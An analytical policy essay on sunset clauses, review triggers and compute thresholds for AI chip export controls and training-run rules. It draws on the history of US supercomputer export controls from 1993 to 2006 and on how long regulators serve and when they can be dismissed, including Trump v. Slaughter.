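Neither Banks's summary nor the December reports explain what would happen after the 18 months. The words "at least" suggest that someone could extend the ban, but don't specify whether that would be the president, BIS or Congress. If the final text doesn't address this, BIS's own policy would probably apply. Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more would still need a licence for China, and BIS would still presume denial unless it had changed its rules. The ban would therefore stop the executive branch from allowing Blackwell sales for 18 months, after which the executive branch could decide again.

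This is a much safer use of an expiry date than 0Y521, because the chips would fall back under an existing licence requirement when the ban ended. The length is less well chosen. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the ban would end in late June 2028, seven months before his term does. Congress usually passes its defence bill in December, so it would have to renew the ban six months early or leave a gap of about six months. A two-year ban would end in December 2028, when that year's defence bill would be due and voters would have just chosen a new president.

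The bill's short term may have made it easier to accept, as Dziuda and Loeper's model would predict. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so a ban until mid-2028 would cost it little relative to its current forecasts. A permanent ban would take away a market it might hope to recover.

### Expiry dates on energy and nuclear rules

In April 2025, President Trump tried to apply expiry dates to a whole field of regulation. His order *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* directed several agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, to put a "conditional sunset" on rules issued under a list of energy and environmental statutes. An existing rule would expire a year after the sunset took effect unless the agency asked for public comment on the rule's costs and benefits and decided to keep it. Each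 extension, and the first term of any new rule, could last up to five years. The order exempted permitting systems authorised by statute and applied only as far as existing law allowed.

Those limits gave agencies room to interpret the order narrowly. In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued a rule that attached expiry dates to several dozen provisions it considered outdated, a small part of its rulebook. A separate order in May 2025 mattered more for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It called for a revision of the commission's entire rulebook within 18 months, so officials had to rewrite rules whether or not they had expiry dates.

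The order's supporters have a reasonable case. Many nuclear rules were written for large water-cooled reactors and fit newer designs badly, and an agency without a deadline can put off revising them for decades. An expiry date shifts the burden of proof from a rule's critics to the agency, which must justify the rule again.

For safety rules, however, a missed deadline does too much harm. A rule that prevents accidents may leave little evidence of its value, because the accidents don't happen. Nuclear rules also depend on one another, so losing a rule on backup power could undermine a safety analysis that assumes backup power is available. American agencies normally have to give reasons before repealing a rule, and critics object that automatic expiry avoids this duty. An agency that was short of staff or too friendly with its industry could remove a protection just by failing to renew it.

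The work of reviewing rules can be enough to defeat a sunset scheme. In January 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would expire after ten years unless it had reviewed them. Local governments and health groups sued. The department withdrew the rule in May 2022, before it took effect, because it concluded that it had badly underestimated the time and money the reviews would take. The Bureau of Industry and Security has far fewer rules to review, but also a much smaller staff.

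### Permits for datacenters

Nuclear licensing is a better model for datacenters than the sunset order. A reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the commission can renew it for up to 20 years at a time, so owners can borrow against decades of expected income. But the rules can change while a licence is in force. The commission also inspects reactors throughout that period and can order changes or a shutdown whenever it finds a danger.

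A licensing law could grant a long permit for a datacenter's site and a shorter authorisation for its AI chips. The building and power supply may last for several decades, while the operator may replace the chips after about five years. An annual permit would make little sense for the building, since construction alone can take more than a year. But a 30-year permit for whatever chips the operator installs would be just as unwise, because the building could hold many times more computing power after two or three replacements. The law could instead require a new decision each time the operator replaces a substantial share of the chips. Operators are already planning a large purchase at that point, so a refusal would strand less capital.

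The law also has to specify what happens if a licence reaches its expiry date before the regulator has decided whether to renew it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a renewal application that the holder filed in time. The second reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, reached the end of its 40-year licence in September 2013 and kept running under this rule until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed the licence in 2018. The rule protects operators from regulatory delays, but it also lets them keep operating for years past the original expiry date.

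Congress exempted export licensing from that provision in the 2018 Act, so a seller whose licence expires while BIS is still considering its renewal application has to stop shipping. That is right for chip exports, but a domestic datacenter permit would continue automatically unless its statute provided otherwise. Six months would be a sensible maximum for the continuation, because an operator could keep running through a backlog but would gain little from prolonging it. The regulator should be free to end the continuation at once if inspectors found a serious violation.

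Overseas datacenters that rent computing power to Chinese companies fall somewhere in between. If BIS declined to renew a licence under its November 2026 rule, it could require the operator to stop serving those customers, and the operator could rent the same chips to someone else. A time limit therefore has far more force over remote access than over a sale, because the government can later interrupt a service it has permitted. The limit still works only if the operator obeys it or the chips have built-in licence enforcement. Terms of one or two years would be reasonable, because they would let BIS reconsider a customer without closing the datacenter.

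## Review triggers and thresholds that must keep up with technology

A control can become outdated long before it expires. In 1992 the US Commerce Department classed any computer that performed 195 million operations a second as high-performance, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). By 1999 ordinary desktop computers performed about 1,300 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. An expiry date would have removed the control along with its outdated threshold. A review trigger requires a body to reconsider a rule, which normally stays in force during the review.

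### Dates, measurements and events

A calendar trigger sets a date for the next review. The agency that runs the rule usually has to start the review, and if it doesn't, the old rule stays. Firms and critics know when to have their evidence ready, but the date may come long after the technology has changed.

A measurement trigger starts a review when a measured quantity reaches a set level, for example when the largest known training run reaches ten times the threshold. Someone has to take the measurement, and often only the firms have the data. If nobody takes it, outsiders may not notice that a review is due, because no deadline has passed.

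An event trigger starts a review after something like an accident, a new product or a formal complaint, and people outside the agency can often set it off. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. But gradual change may never produce an event or prompt anyone to raise a concern, in which case the rule stays as it is.

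Chip controls could include an event trigger that requires a review when a company sells a product designed to fall just outside a rule. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that combined a high processing score with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and BIS took until October 2023 to drop the connection test. A duty to review the rule within 90 days of the first such sale might have brought that change several months earlier.

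The law also has to say what happens when an agency skips a review. The *Export Administration Act of 1979* required Commerce to review its whole control list every year. For some less sensitive goods, an exporter could complain that Commerce had not reviewed an item for more than a year. If Commerce then failed to finish the review within 90 days, the item came off the list immediately. Exporters could force a slow agency to act, but a missed deadline could end a control that was still needed. Congress limited this procedure to goods that the United States could already sell to China after notifying its allies, so a mistake would have done little harm, but it would be reckless to apply the procedure to leading AI chips.

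### How fast a threshold falls behind

Suppose a measured quantity grows by a factor g each year and an agency resets the threshold every T years. Just before each review, the threshold has fallen behind by a factor of

g^T.

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI finds that the performance of individual chips on 16-bit numbers has risen much more slowly, by 36 percent a year.

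| Years between reviews | Drift in training compute (g = 5) | Drift in single-chip performance (g = 1.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 625 | 3.4 |

These figures depend heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI puts growth in training compute at four- to sixfold a year, so the drift over four years could be between 256-fold and about 1,300-fold.

By the same formula, an agency must review a threshold at least every log k ÷ log g years to keep the drift below a factor of k. For a factor of two, that means every five months for training compute but only every 2.3 years for chips. T includes any delay before a new threshold takes effect. If an agency reviews a training threshold annually and each change takes another six months to come into force, the drift reaches 5^1.5, or about 11.

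Despite a 625-fold drift, most small developers would stay below a fixed threshold for years, because the cost of reaching it falls much more slowly than the frontier grows. At $2 an hour, the 94 million H100 hours needed for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $190 million. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, so the same run would cost about $38 million four years later. Few universities or small companies could afford that, though the regulator would still have more models to deal with.

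### The opposite error

The drift formula assumes that a regulator wants to cover the largest current training runs. If it wants to catch models with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold can become too high instead, because developers keep getting the same performance from less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of this improvement, ranging from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. One comes from the prices of using models, not from training, so they don't all measure the same thing.

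If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's order adopted that threshold, would need about 4 × 10^24 three years later. That is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. Some abilities may improve more slowly than this average, but developers can also make a small model more capable by training it to imitate a large one, or by having it reason for longer, as OpenAI did with o1-mini.

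The same compute threshold can be too low for a regulator that wants to watch only the biggest projects and too high for one that wants to catch dangerous models. Raising it would exempt more of the harmless models but also miss more of the dangerous ones.

### American computer controls, 1993 to 2006

The US government's longest attempt to keep a computing threshold up to date began in the 1990s. The Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula accounted for processor speed and the length of the numbers handled, but not for how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory.

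In 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. That was the level industry lobbyists had asked for, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. Japan, the other main supplier, would accept only 1,500, and the United States adopted that figure in 1994.

From 1996 the US Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Western Europe and Japan were in tier 1 and could buy computers without a licence, while tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. The main disputes were over tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. By January 2002 presidents had revised the controls seven times.

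| Announced | New level in MTOPS | What the level applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 2,000 (1,500 as adopted in 1994) | Definition of a supercomputer, previously 195 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
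| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

The threshold rose from 195 to 190,000 in roughly 99 months. That is a factor of 974, or 9.9 doublings, so it doubled about every ten months. By the industry's rule of thumb, processor speeds doubled every 18 months, which would have produced only about a 45-fold rise. The rest came from servers that combined many processors and from a decision to relax Cold War controls. The starting and final figures are not fully comparable, because the first defined a supercomputer and the second applied to sales to particular countries.

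The revisions also came at very uneven intervals. The administration made none between the 1995 announcement and July 1999, then five in two and a half years. According to the Arms Control Association, it had postponed the 1999 revision for months to avoid partisan attacks, because a congressional committee was investigating transfers of American technology to China. Because reviews had no fixed date, their timing depended heavily on politics.

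### The 1998 defence act

After reports that American computers had reached Russian and Chinese weapons institutes, Congress took some control over the threshold. In November 1997 it passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of four departments or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to inspect every such computer after delivery.

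The president could raise the notification level, but first had to send Congress a report that covered three subjects, set out in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*:

1. How far other countries could supply computers between the old and new levels.
2. All the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level.
3. The effect of those uses on American national security.

The new level could take effect only after a waiting period, originally 180 days. HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) reported that supporters of a shorter wait argued some products could become obsolete in that time. At the doubling time of ten months, a threshold would fall behind by a factor of 1.5 during a six-month wait alone. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

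The inspections had the same problem. Tier 3 countries received 390 high-performance computers in the law's first reporting year, and Commerce visited 104. It found more than half of the computers in use at utilities, communications companies and financial firms. William Reinsch of the export bureau said in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement that technology had already passed the 2,000 MTOPS level. Inspectors were checking ordinary business machines when they could have been checking more suspicious buyers.

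The required reports were poor from the start. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the president's August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of the 172 military uses that an earlier government-sponsored study had identified, and didn't assess what any of these uses would mean for national security. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had relied on the old study because they lacked the resources for a new one.

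### The decision to allow 190,000 MTOPS

In August 2001 an alliance of computer companies asked the government to raise the threshold from 85,000 MTOPS. The companies expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to be sold in large numbers in early 2002, and such a server would score about 190,000 MTOPS. President George W. Bush's report of December 2001 adopted that forecast and named ten manufacturers.

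For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO checked with all ten companies. By May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making the server. Some of the others planned to introduce one in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. Commerce could have done its own study of the foreign supply, but its officials told GAO the industry had already made its case informally. Senior officials also said the department lacked the resources for such studies.

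In the other two parts of the president's report, GAO found little relevant analysis of what a foreign military could do with computers between the old and new levels, and no assessment of how American security would be affected if China or Russia obtained them. The report said such computers would be of little use to countries with no experience using them, but China and Russia had that experience. A nuclear weapons agency had concluded in 2001 that computers of just 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the new level was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on military uses.

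Keeping the old threshold for another year would have done little harm. The Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

In its reply, Commerce said it had consulted the other departments, allied governments and individual companies, and analysed the world market. It conceded that the market had perhaps not developed as quickly as expected, but said the three subjects in the law left out the most important trend, which was that buyers could link small computers together to match a large one. Commerce said the threshold therefore no longer controlled much. It also denied that the industry's request alone had prompted the review, although officials had told GAO that the letter prompted the formal effort to raise the threshold.

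Commerce's best argument was that computers could be linked, a point GAO had stressed in 2000. The threshold was then 28,000 MTOPS, and people had already built systems of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. One laboratory in India, a tier 3 country, had such a system. GAO replied in 2002 that linked computers were harder to run and that a higher threshold would let foreign buyers avoid that difficulty. It also cited an October 2001 Defense study, which concluded that linked systems did not match large single machines. The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticisms but thought effective control was no longer possible. It pointed out that US nuclear laboratories were themselves moving to linked computers.

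The State Department was largely right about the technology, since linked processors soon became the normal way to build a supercomputer. But that didn't excuse the missing analysis, because if the control no longer worked, the president could have presented evidence of this in the report.

Under the law, a new threshold could take effect even if the report justifying it was poor. The 60 days ended and the new level applied from March 2002, five months before GAO published its criticisms. Congress could have blocked the change only by passing another law. President Bush changed the threshold again in 2006, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that his report still didn't fully cover the three subjects.

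### Replacing the measure

The unit of measurement, MTOPS, was also out of date by the late 1990s. A study for Commerce and Defense called it a poor benchmark in 1995, and GAO reported in 2000 that government experts and the industry considered it invalid. Commerce replied in 2002 that the 1998 defence act required it to use MTOPS. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions.

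The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally replaced MTOPS in April 2006. The government didn't have to repeal the act to do this. It sent Congress a report on the new level, so the act was probably less of an obstacle than Commerce had suggested. The new score counted only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplied a computer's speed by 0.9 if it used vector processors, a specialised design with more military value, and by 0.3 otherwise. The threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, so an ordinary machine could perform 2.5 trillion operations a second before it needed a licence, and a vector machine about 0.83 trillion.

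This measure was sensible in 2006, when BIS was mainly concerned with weapons simulations. But it gave no weight to the 16-bit operations on which AI training later depended, so it would exclude the 990 trillion operations a second used to calculate an H100's TPP score. When BIS restricted AI chips in 2022, it had to use a different measure. A review that could change only the threshold would not have addressed this problem.

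BIS also admitted in 2006 that it had "repeatedly overlooked" an outdated threshold. The regulations exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a special review procedure. From 1998 the relevant control began at 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption covered nothing, but the number stayed in the regulations for eight more years. AI rules could easily have the same problem, because chip thresholds appear in several places in the export regulations. Each threshold should appear once, and every other provision should refer to it.

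### Automatic increases

Indexing would avoid repeated decisions by raising a threshold according to a formula. The 1979 Act allowed Commerce to provide for annual increases in the performance levels above which goods required a licence. Goods that fell below the new level would leave the control list unless another department objected and Commerce agreed. But Commerce did not have to use this power, and officials decided each of the seven computer revisions separately.

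In September 1993 Senator Dianne Feinstein and two colleagues introduced the *High Technology Indexation Act of 1993*, which would have made indexing compulsory. For most countries that had signed the main treaties against nuclear weapons, it would have ended special security conditions on any supercomputer that scored up to about 15 percent of the average of the two fastest on the market. Congress did not pass the bill.

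One expensive machine can easily distort a formula like this. If the two fastest machines both score 100, the threshold is 15. If a manufacturer then releases a machine that scores 500, the average of the top two rises to 300 and the threshold triples to 45, loosening the conditions for everyone.

The Defense Department blocked another attempt in 1999. Its deputy secretary, John Hamre, said the department had refused to accept automatic indexing. President Clinton's chief of staff, John Podesta, still wanted a method that relied less on "ad hoc judgments". He planned a review every six months and hoped to tie the controls to processors sold in huge numbers.

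Indexing can also be stricter than an official's judgement. In October 2022 BIS set its main threshold for AI chips at a TPP of 4,800. Had it risen 36 percent a year, it would have reached about 13,000 by January 2026, when BIS began case-by-case review for chips below 21,000. The indexed threshold would have excluded the H200, which scores about 15,800, from that review.

However, the result depends on whose chips the index follows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100. Performance therefore grew about 78 percent a year, partly because newer chips calculate with lower-precision numbers. An index based on that rate would have reached about 32,000 by January 2026, and the H200 would have qualified easily. Indexing thus shifts much of the lobbying to the choice of data, but at least that happens before anyone knows which products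 will benefit.

### Reviews in other fields and in AI law

| Rule | When the number or list comes up for review | Who can change it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing clause of the 1979 Act | Every year, if Commerce chose to use it | Commerce | Congress repealed the Act in 2018 |
| US list of dangerous pathogens and toxins | At least every two years | The health and agriculture departments | Several revisions, some very slow |
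| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | When necessary | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No change |
| California threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Every year | The legislature, with advice from a state department | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

Sastry and colleagues recommended the pathogen review as a model for compute. The law Congress passed in 2002 requires the two departments to consider how contagious an agent is, how badly it harms people and whether treatments exist. If their review is late, the old list stays in force.

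The departments carry out the reviews but can take many years to act on them. In January 2016 they proposed removing several agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock. Researchers had complained that the security rules made it harder to develop vaccines. The departments dropped the proposal a year later and removed the three species only after another review, which ended in December 2024. They can act much faster on a new danger. In November 2021 they added artificial hybrids of the viruses behind SARS and Covid-19 through a rule that took effect at once. A delay of nearly nine years is tolerable for a bacterium whose danger has barely changed, but a training threshold would fall behind by a factor of more than a million in that time.

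The EU's AI Act gives the Commission much stronger powers over its compute threshold. The Commission must amend the figure when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and can raise or lower it. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also apply the strictest duties to a model below the threshold if evidence such as its test results or number of users justifies it, which addresses the problem of dangerous models that need little compute.

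The EU AI Act sets no date for reviewing its threshold of 10^25 operations, although it requires the Commission to review the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs used 125 times as much by December 2026. The largest run of known size that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or fifty times the threshold. The Commission may have good reasons to leave the threshold alone, since raising it would exempt models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Without a scheduled review, though, the Commission doesn't have to explain its decision.

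California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a date for review but gives the reviewer less power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of the models and developers covered. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this. Only the legislature can adopt the changes, normally with the governor's signature, so either chamber could ignore the advice and leave the threshold at 10^26 operations.

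Two features of SB 53 make delay less harmful. It counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. It also applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that crosses the threshold as training gets cheaper will face fewer obligations than a large one.

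### Thresholds for chips

A review every two years is frequent enough for a chip threshold, since single-chip performance changes by less than a factor of two in that time. By this measure, the 24-month freeze in the AI OVERWATCH Act would do little harm. If BIS misses a review, the existing threshold should stay in force, because the agency cannot recall chips sold under a looser one. BIS should also be free to tighten the threshold at any time, for example when a company launches a chip just below it.

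Before loosening a threshold, BIS should have to prove its claims about foreign supply. If it argues that Huawei can already supply a comparable chip, an independent reviewer should check how many of those chips Huawei makes and sells. The 2002 decision shows why catalogues and forecasts aren't enough. The waiting period should begin only when the reviewer has confirmed that the report covers everything the law requires. An inspector general would be a safer choice for this than GAO, because Congress can remove the head of GAO, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

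Indexing would work better as a ceiling than as an automatic increase. Congress could choose a published measure of chip performance and let BIS raise the threshold up to the indexed level. A higher threshold would need a new law. BIS could then adapt to ordinary technical progress without Congress, but a chip maker couldn't get a much larger increase just by persuading the White House.

Chip thresholds also need a limit on quantity, because developers normally train AI on many linked chips. About 3.3 chips that score just under 4,800 match the processing score of one H100. Matching 40,000 H100s would take about 132,000 of these chips, plus more power and networking, and a government could afford that. The November 2026 limit of 12,000,000 TPP for datacenters that serve Chinese companies addresses this for rented computing power. That limit will need yearly review, because the largest AI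 computing clusters grow about 2.5-fold annually.

### Thresholds for training runs

A regulator with the power to change training thresholds should review them at least once a year. The thresholds should not rise automatically, because that would exempt dangerous models that better algorithms had made possible to train with less compute. If the regulator misses a review, the old threshold should stay, because covering more models puts relatively little burden on small developers in the short term. The European Commission's powers come closest to what is needed, and a yearly review deadline like California's would improve them.

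Test results should also be able to trigger a review before the yearly date. If government testers find that a model trained with less than a tenth of the threshold amount of compute matches larger models at a dangerous task, such as helping to design a pathogen, the regulator should have 90 days to lower the threshold, bring that model under the rules individually or publish its reasons for doing neither. The testers need access to models below the threshold, because otherwise they will examine only models the rules already cover.

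A licence to train a model needs a more cautious threshold than a duty to report one. A regulator can test a model's abilities only once it exists, so a decision before training must rely mainly on the planned compute. Developers also need to know the threshold before they commit chips and money. A regulator should therefore apply a new licensing threshold only to runs that start after a notice period of perhaps three months, while a new reporting threshold could apply to existing models at once.

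## Fixed terms and term limits for the people in charge

As well as setting expiry dates and reviews for laws and rules, governments can limit how long one person runs a regulator. The theory of capture supports such limits because it predicts that officials and firms find it easier to trade favours the longer they deal with each other.

### Four devices

A fixed term sets the date an appointment ends. The official knows how long they have to get something done, and the government has to decide on that date whether to keep them. A fixed term alone doesn't prevent an earlier dismissal.

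Officials who cannot be reappointed do not need to please whoever would have renewed their appointment. But they will need another job when their term ends, possibly in the industry they oversee.

Staggered terms end in different years for different members of a board, so a new government inherits some of its predecessor's appointees. Anyone who wants to win over the board has to persuade people chosen at different times.

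Officials with protection from dismissal can be removed only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. This lets them refuse a president's instructions, but it equally protects officials who serve the industry's interests.

Drafters need separate provisions to limit how long an official serves and to protect that official from dismissal. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, until his death in 1972, and Congress later limited directors to a single ten-year term without protecting them from dismissal. Of the seven directors who served between 1973 and early 2025, only Robert Mueller completed ten years, and Congress then gave him two more. Presidents dismissed two of the others, and the remaining four left early.

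Limits on reappointment can also fail. Members of the Federal Election Commission may serve only one six-year term, but they can stay on until a successor takes over. Ellen Weintraub held her seat for 23 years, 18 of them after her term had ended, according to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*. President Trump then dismissed her.

### How quickly a government can fill a board

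The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members on staggered five-year terms, one of which ends each June. A president who took office in January 2029 could fill four of the five seats, one each year from 2029 to 2032. More generally, on a board of n seats with T-year terms, a government in office for four years fills an average of 4n/T seats.

| Board | Average number of seats filled in four years |
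|---|---|
| Five seats, five-year terms (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | 4 |
| Five seats, seven-year terms (Federal Trade Commission) | 2.9 |
| Five seats, ten-year terms | 2 |
| Seven seats, 14-year terms (Federal Reserve Board) | 2 |

Five-year terms therefore delay a president's control of a five-member board but don't prevent it. A president who inherited no allies on the nuclear commission would have a majority after about two and a half years. It usually takes less time because the law lets one party hold at most three of the five seats, so the president's party often starts with two and needs only one more. Members also leave early, and the chair of a commission customarily resigns when the other party wins the White House.

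Slow turnover still has some value. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, argues in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter* that a five-member commission normally loses about one member a year, so its policy changes gradually. He contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency, which has a single head and has repeatedly reversed its climate policy. American chip policy has been at least as erratic as the agency's climate policy.

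### What happens when officials cannot stay

Most of the evidence on term limits comes from elected officials. In 2002 John Carey and three colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 American states, some of which had recently limited legislators' terms. They reported in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006) that the limits hardly changed the kind of people who won office. But term-limited legislators paid less attention to their districts, and influence shifted from legislative leaders and committee chairs to governors and state agencies. In *Implementing Term Limits* (2017), a long study of Michigan, Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson and Lyke Thompson found that inexperienced legislators relied more on lobbyists for information and did less to monitor state agencies.

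Term limits also seem to reduce effort. Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall found in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (2022) that state legislators who could not run again sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes.

*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose, 2011) uses American governors to separate two effects of term limits. Under a two-term limit, a governor in the second and final term has less reason to please voters, but also has more experience and has already satisfied voters once. Comparing first and second terms therefore can't separate the two effects. The separation is possible because some states used to allow only one term.

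Alt and his colleagues isolated the effect of the re-election incentive by comparing first-term governors who could run again with those who could not. They isolated the effect of competence by comparing first-term and second-term governors who could not run again. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under the governors who could run again in the first comparison and under the second-term governors in the second. A strict one-term limit loses the benefits of both the re-election incentive and the greater competence of re-elected officials.

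This evidence applies only partly to regulators. A commissioner seeks reappointment from a president and senators, who may want something quite different from the public. Removing that incentive could be an improvement if a chip maker has influence with the president. The loss of competence is more worrying, because a new head who doesn't understand chips has to rely on staff or the industry.

Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) found that state commissions that set electricity prices reviewed those prices more often when commissioners served longer terms, and households paid less. This is the opposite of what we would expect if capture grew with time in office. Her explanation is that officials who are worried about their next appointment avoid decisions that would make a powerful firm complain publicly, and a longer term reduces that worry. The states differed in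 other ways too, but the result is a good reason not to give the head of a compute regulator a term of only two or three years.

The legal length of a term can also be a poor guide to how long people actually serve. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, compared central banks' legal independence with how often their governors changed. In developing countries, frequent changes of governor predicted inflation, but legal independence did not. Some of the causation may run the other way, since governments can dismiss a governor because inflation is high.

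### The American law on dismissal

In 1926 the Supreme Court ruled in *Myers v. United States* that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, so it was not truly executive. Congress later created many more commissions with protected members.

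The Court began narrowing that exception in 2010, and in 2020 it struck down the protection against removal for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct, although the law required such grounds for removal.

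On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The trade commission makes binding rules, investigates firms and decides cases against them, and sues in federal court. The majority held that these are executive powers and that the president must be able to dismiss at will the people who use them. Chief Justice Roberts argued that voters can then hold the president responsible, whereas a commission insulated from the president often becomes more subservient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, answered that the Constitution has no provision on dismissal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

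The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her case continued (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The majority in Slaughter's case linked the Federal Reserve to the early national banks, a history no AI regulator shares.

Presidents no longer have to wait for staggered terms to end. Even before the ruling, Trump had dismissed or tried to dismiss 20 protected members on 12 of the 17 full-time boards with such members, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission went from five members to one after Trump removed three Democrats and a Republican resigned. The remaining member has continued to issue safety standards and settle cases alone. In July 2026,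 less than two weeks after the ruling, Trump removed the members of the Election Assistance Commission (Turley, 2026, *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission*).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose long licences are a useful model for datacenters, is also vulnerable to presidential dismissals. Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025, and critics fear that he or a later president could use the Supreme Court's ruling to dismiss the rest, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026).

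### What Congress can still give an AI regulator

An agency that licensed AI models, set binding standards or fined developers would almost certainly hold executive power. Congress could still put a five-member board in charge and stagger its terms, but the president could dismiss any member at any time.

The ruling does not affect fixed terms themselves. In 1789 James Madison proposed that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a set number of years unless the president removed him sooner, and the majority cited this proposal with approval. Under such an arrangement, the Senate votes regularly on whether an official should continue, although it can't prevent a dismissal before the term ends.

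Congress can also regulate how a board decides. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority of votes. If no party could hold more than three of five seats and every decision needed four votes, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party. But Kelliher points out that a lifelong party member can register as an independent before being nominated, that a president can leave the other party's seats empty, and that the courts may strike down rules on party balance or minimum numbers.

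A minimum number of members suits a licensing body, but it would be dangerous for a board that has to act to stop a release, because a president could empty the board. From February to August 2017 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had too few members to act and couldn't approve major gas pipelines. Under an approval system like the MONITOR Act's, releases would stop if the board couldn't meet, so a president who wanted models released would have to keep enough members in place. If developers could release a model unless the board objected, a president could use the same rule to disable oversight by dismissing three people.

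A body that only investigates and reports may be able to keep members who are protected from dismissal. The majority mentioned an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", but it did not settle how far that distinction goes. Congress could test the distinction with a panel that reviewed compute thresholds, published its evidence and left the decision to BIS or to Congress. Its members would be more secure than inspectors general, whom presidents can dismiss. Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night in January 2025.

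### Who runs the existing and proposed bodies

The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The post has no fixed term, and the president could dismiss its holder at will long before the 2026 ruling. A separate problem was that BIS had no confirmed head from 2018 to 2022, and acting officials ran it. A fixed term might have helped with that, but it only makes vacancies fall on predictable dates, and the president and Senate still have to fill them.

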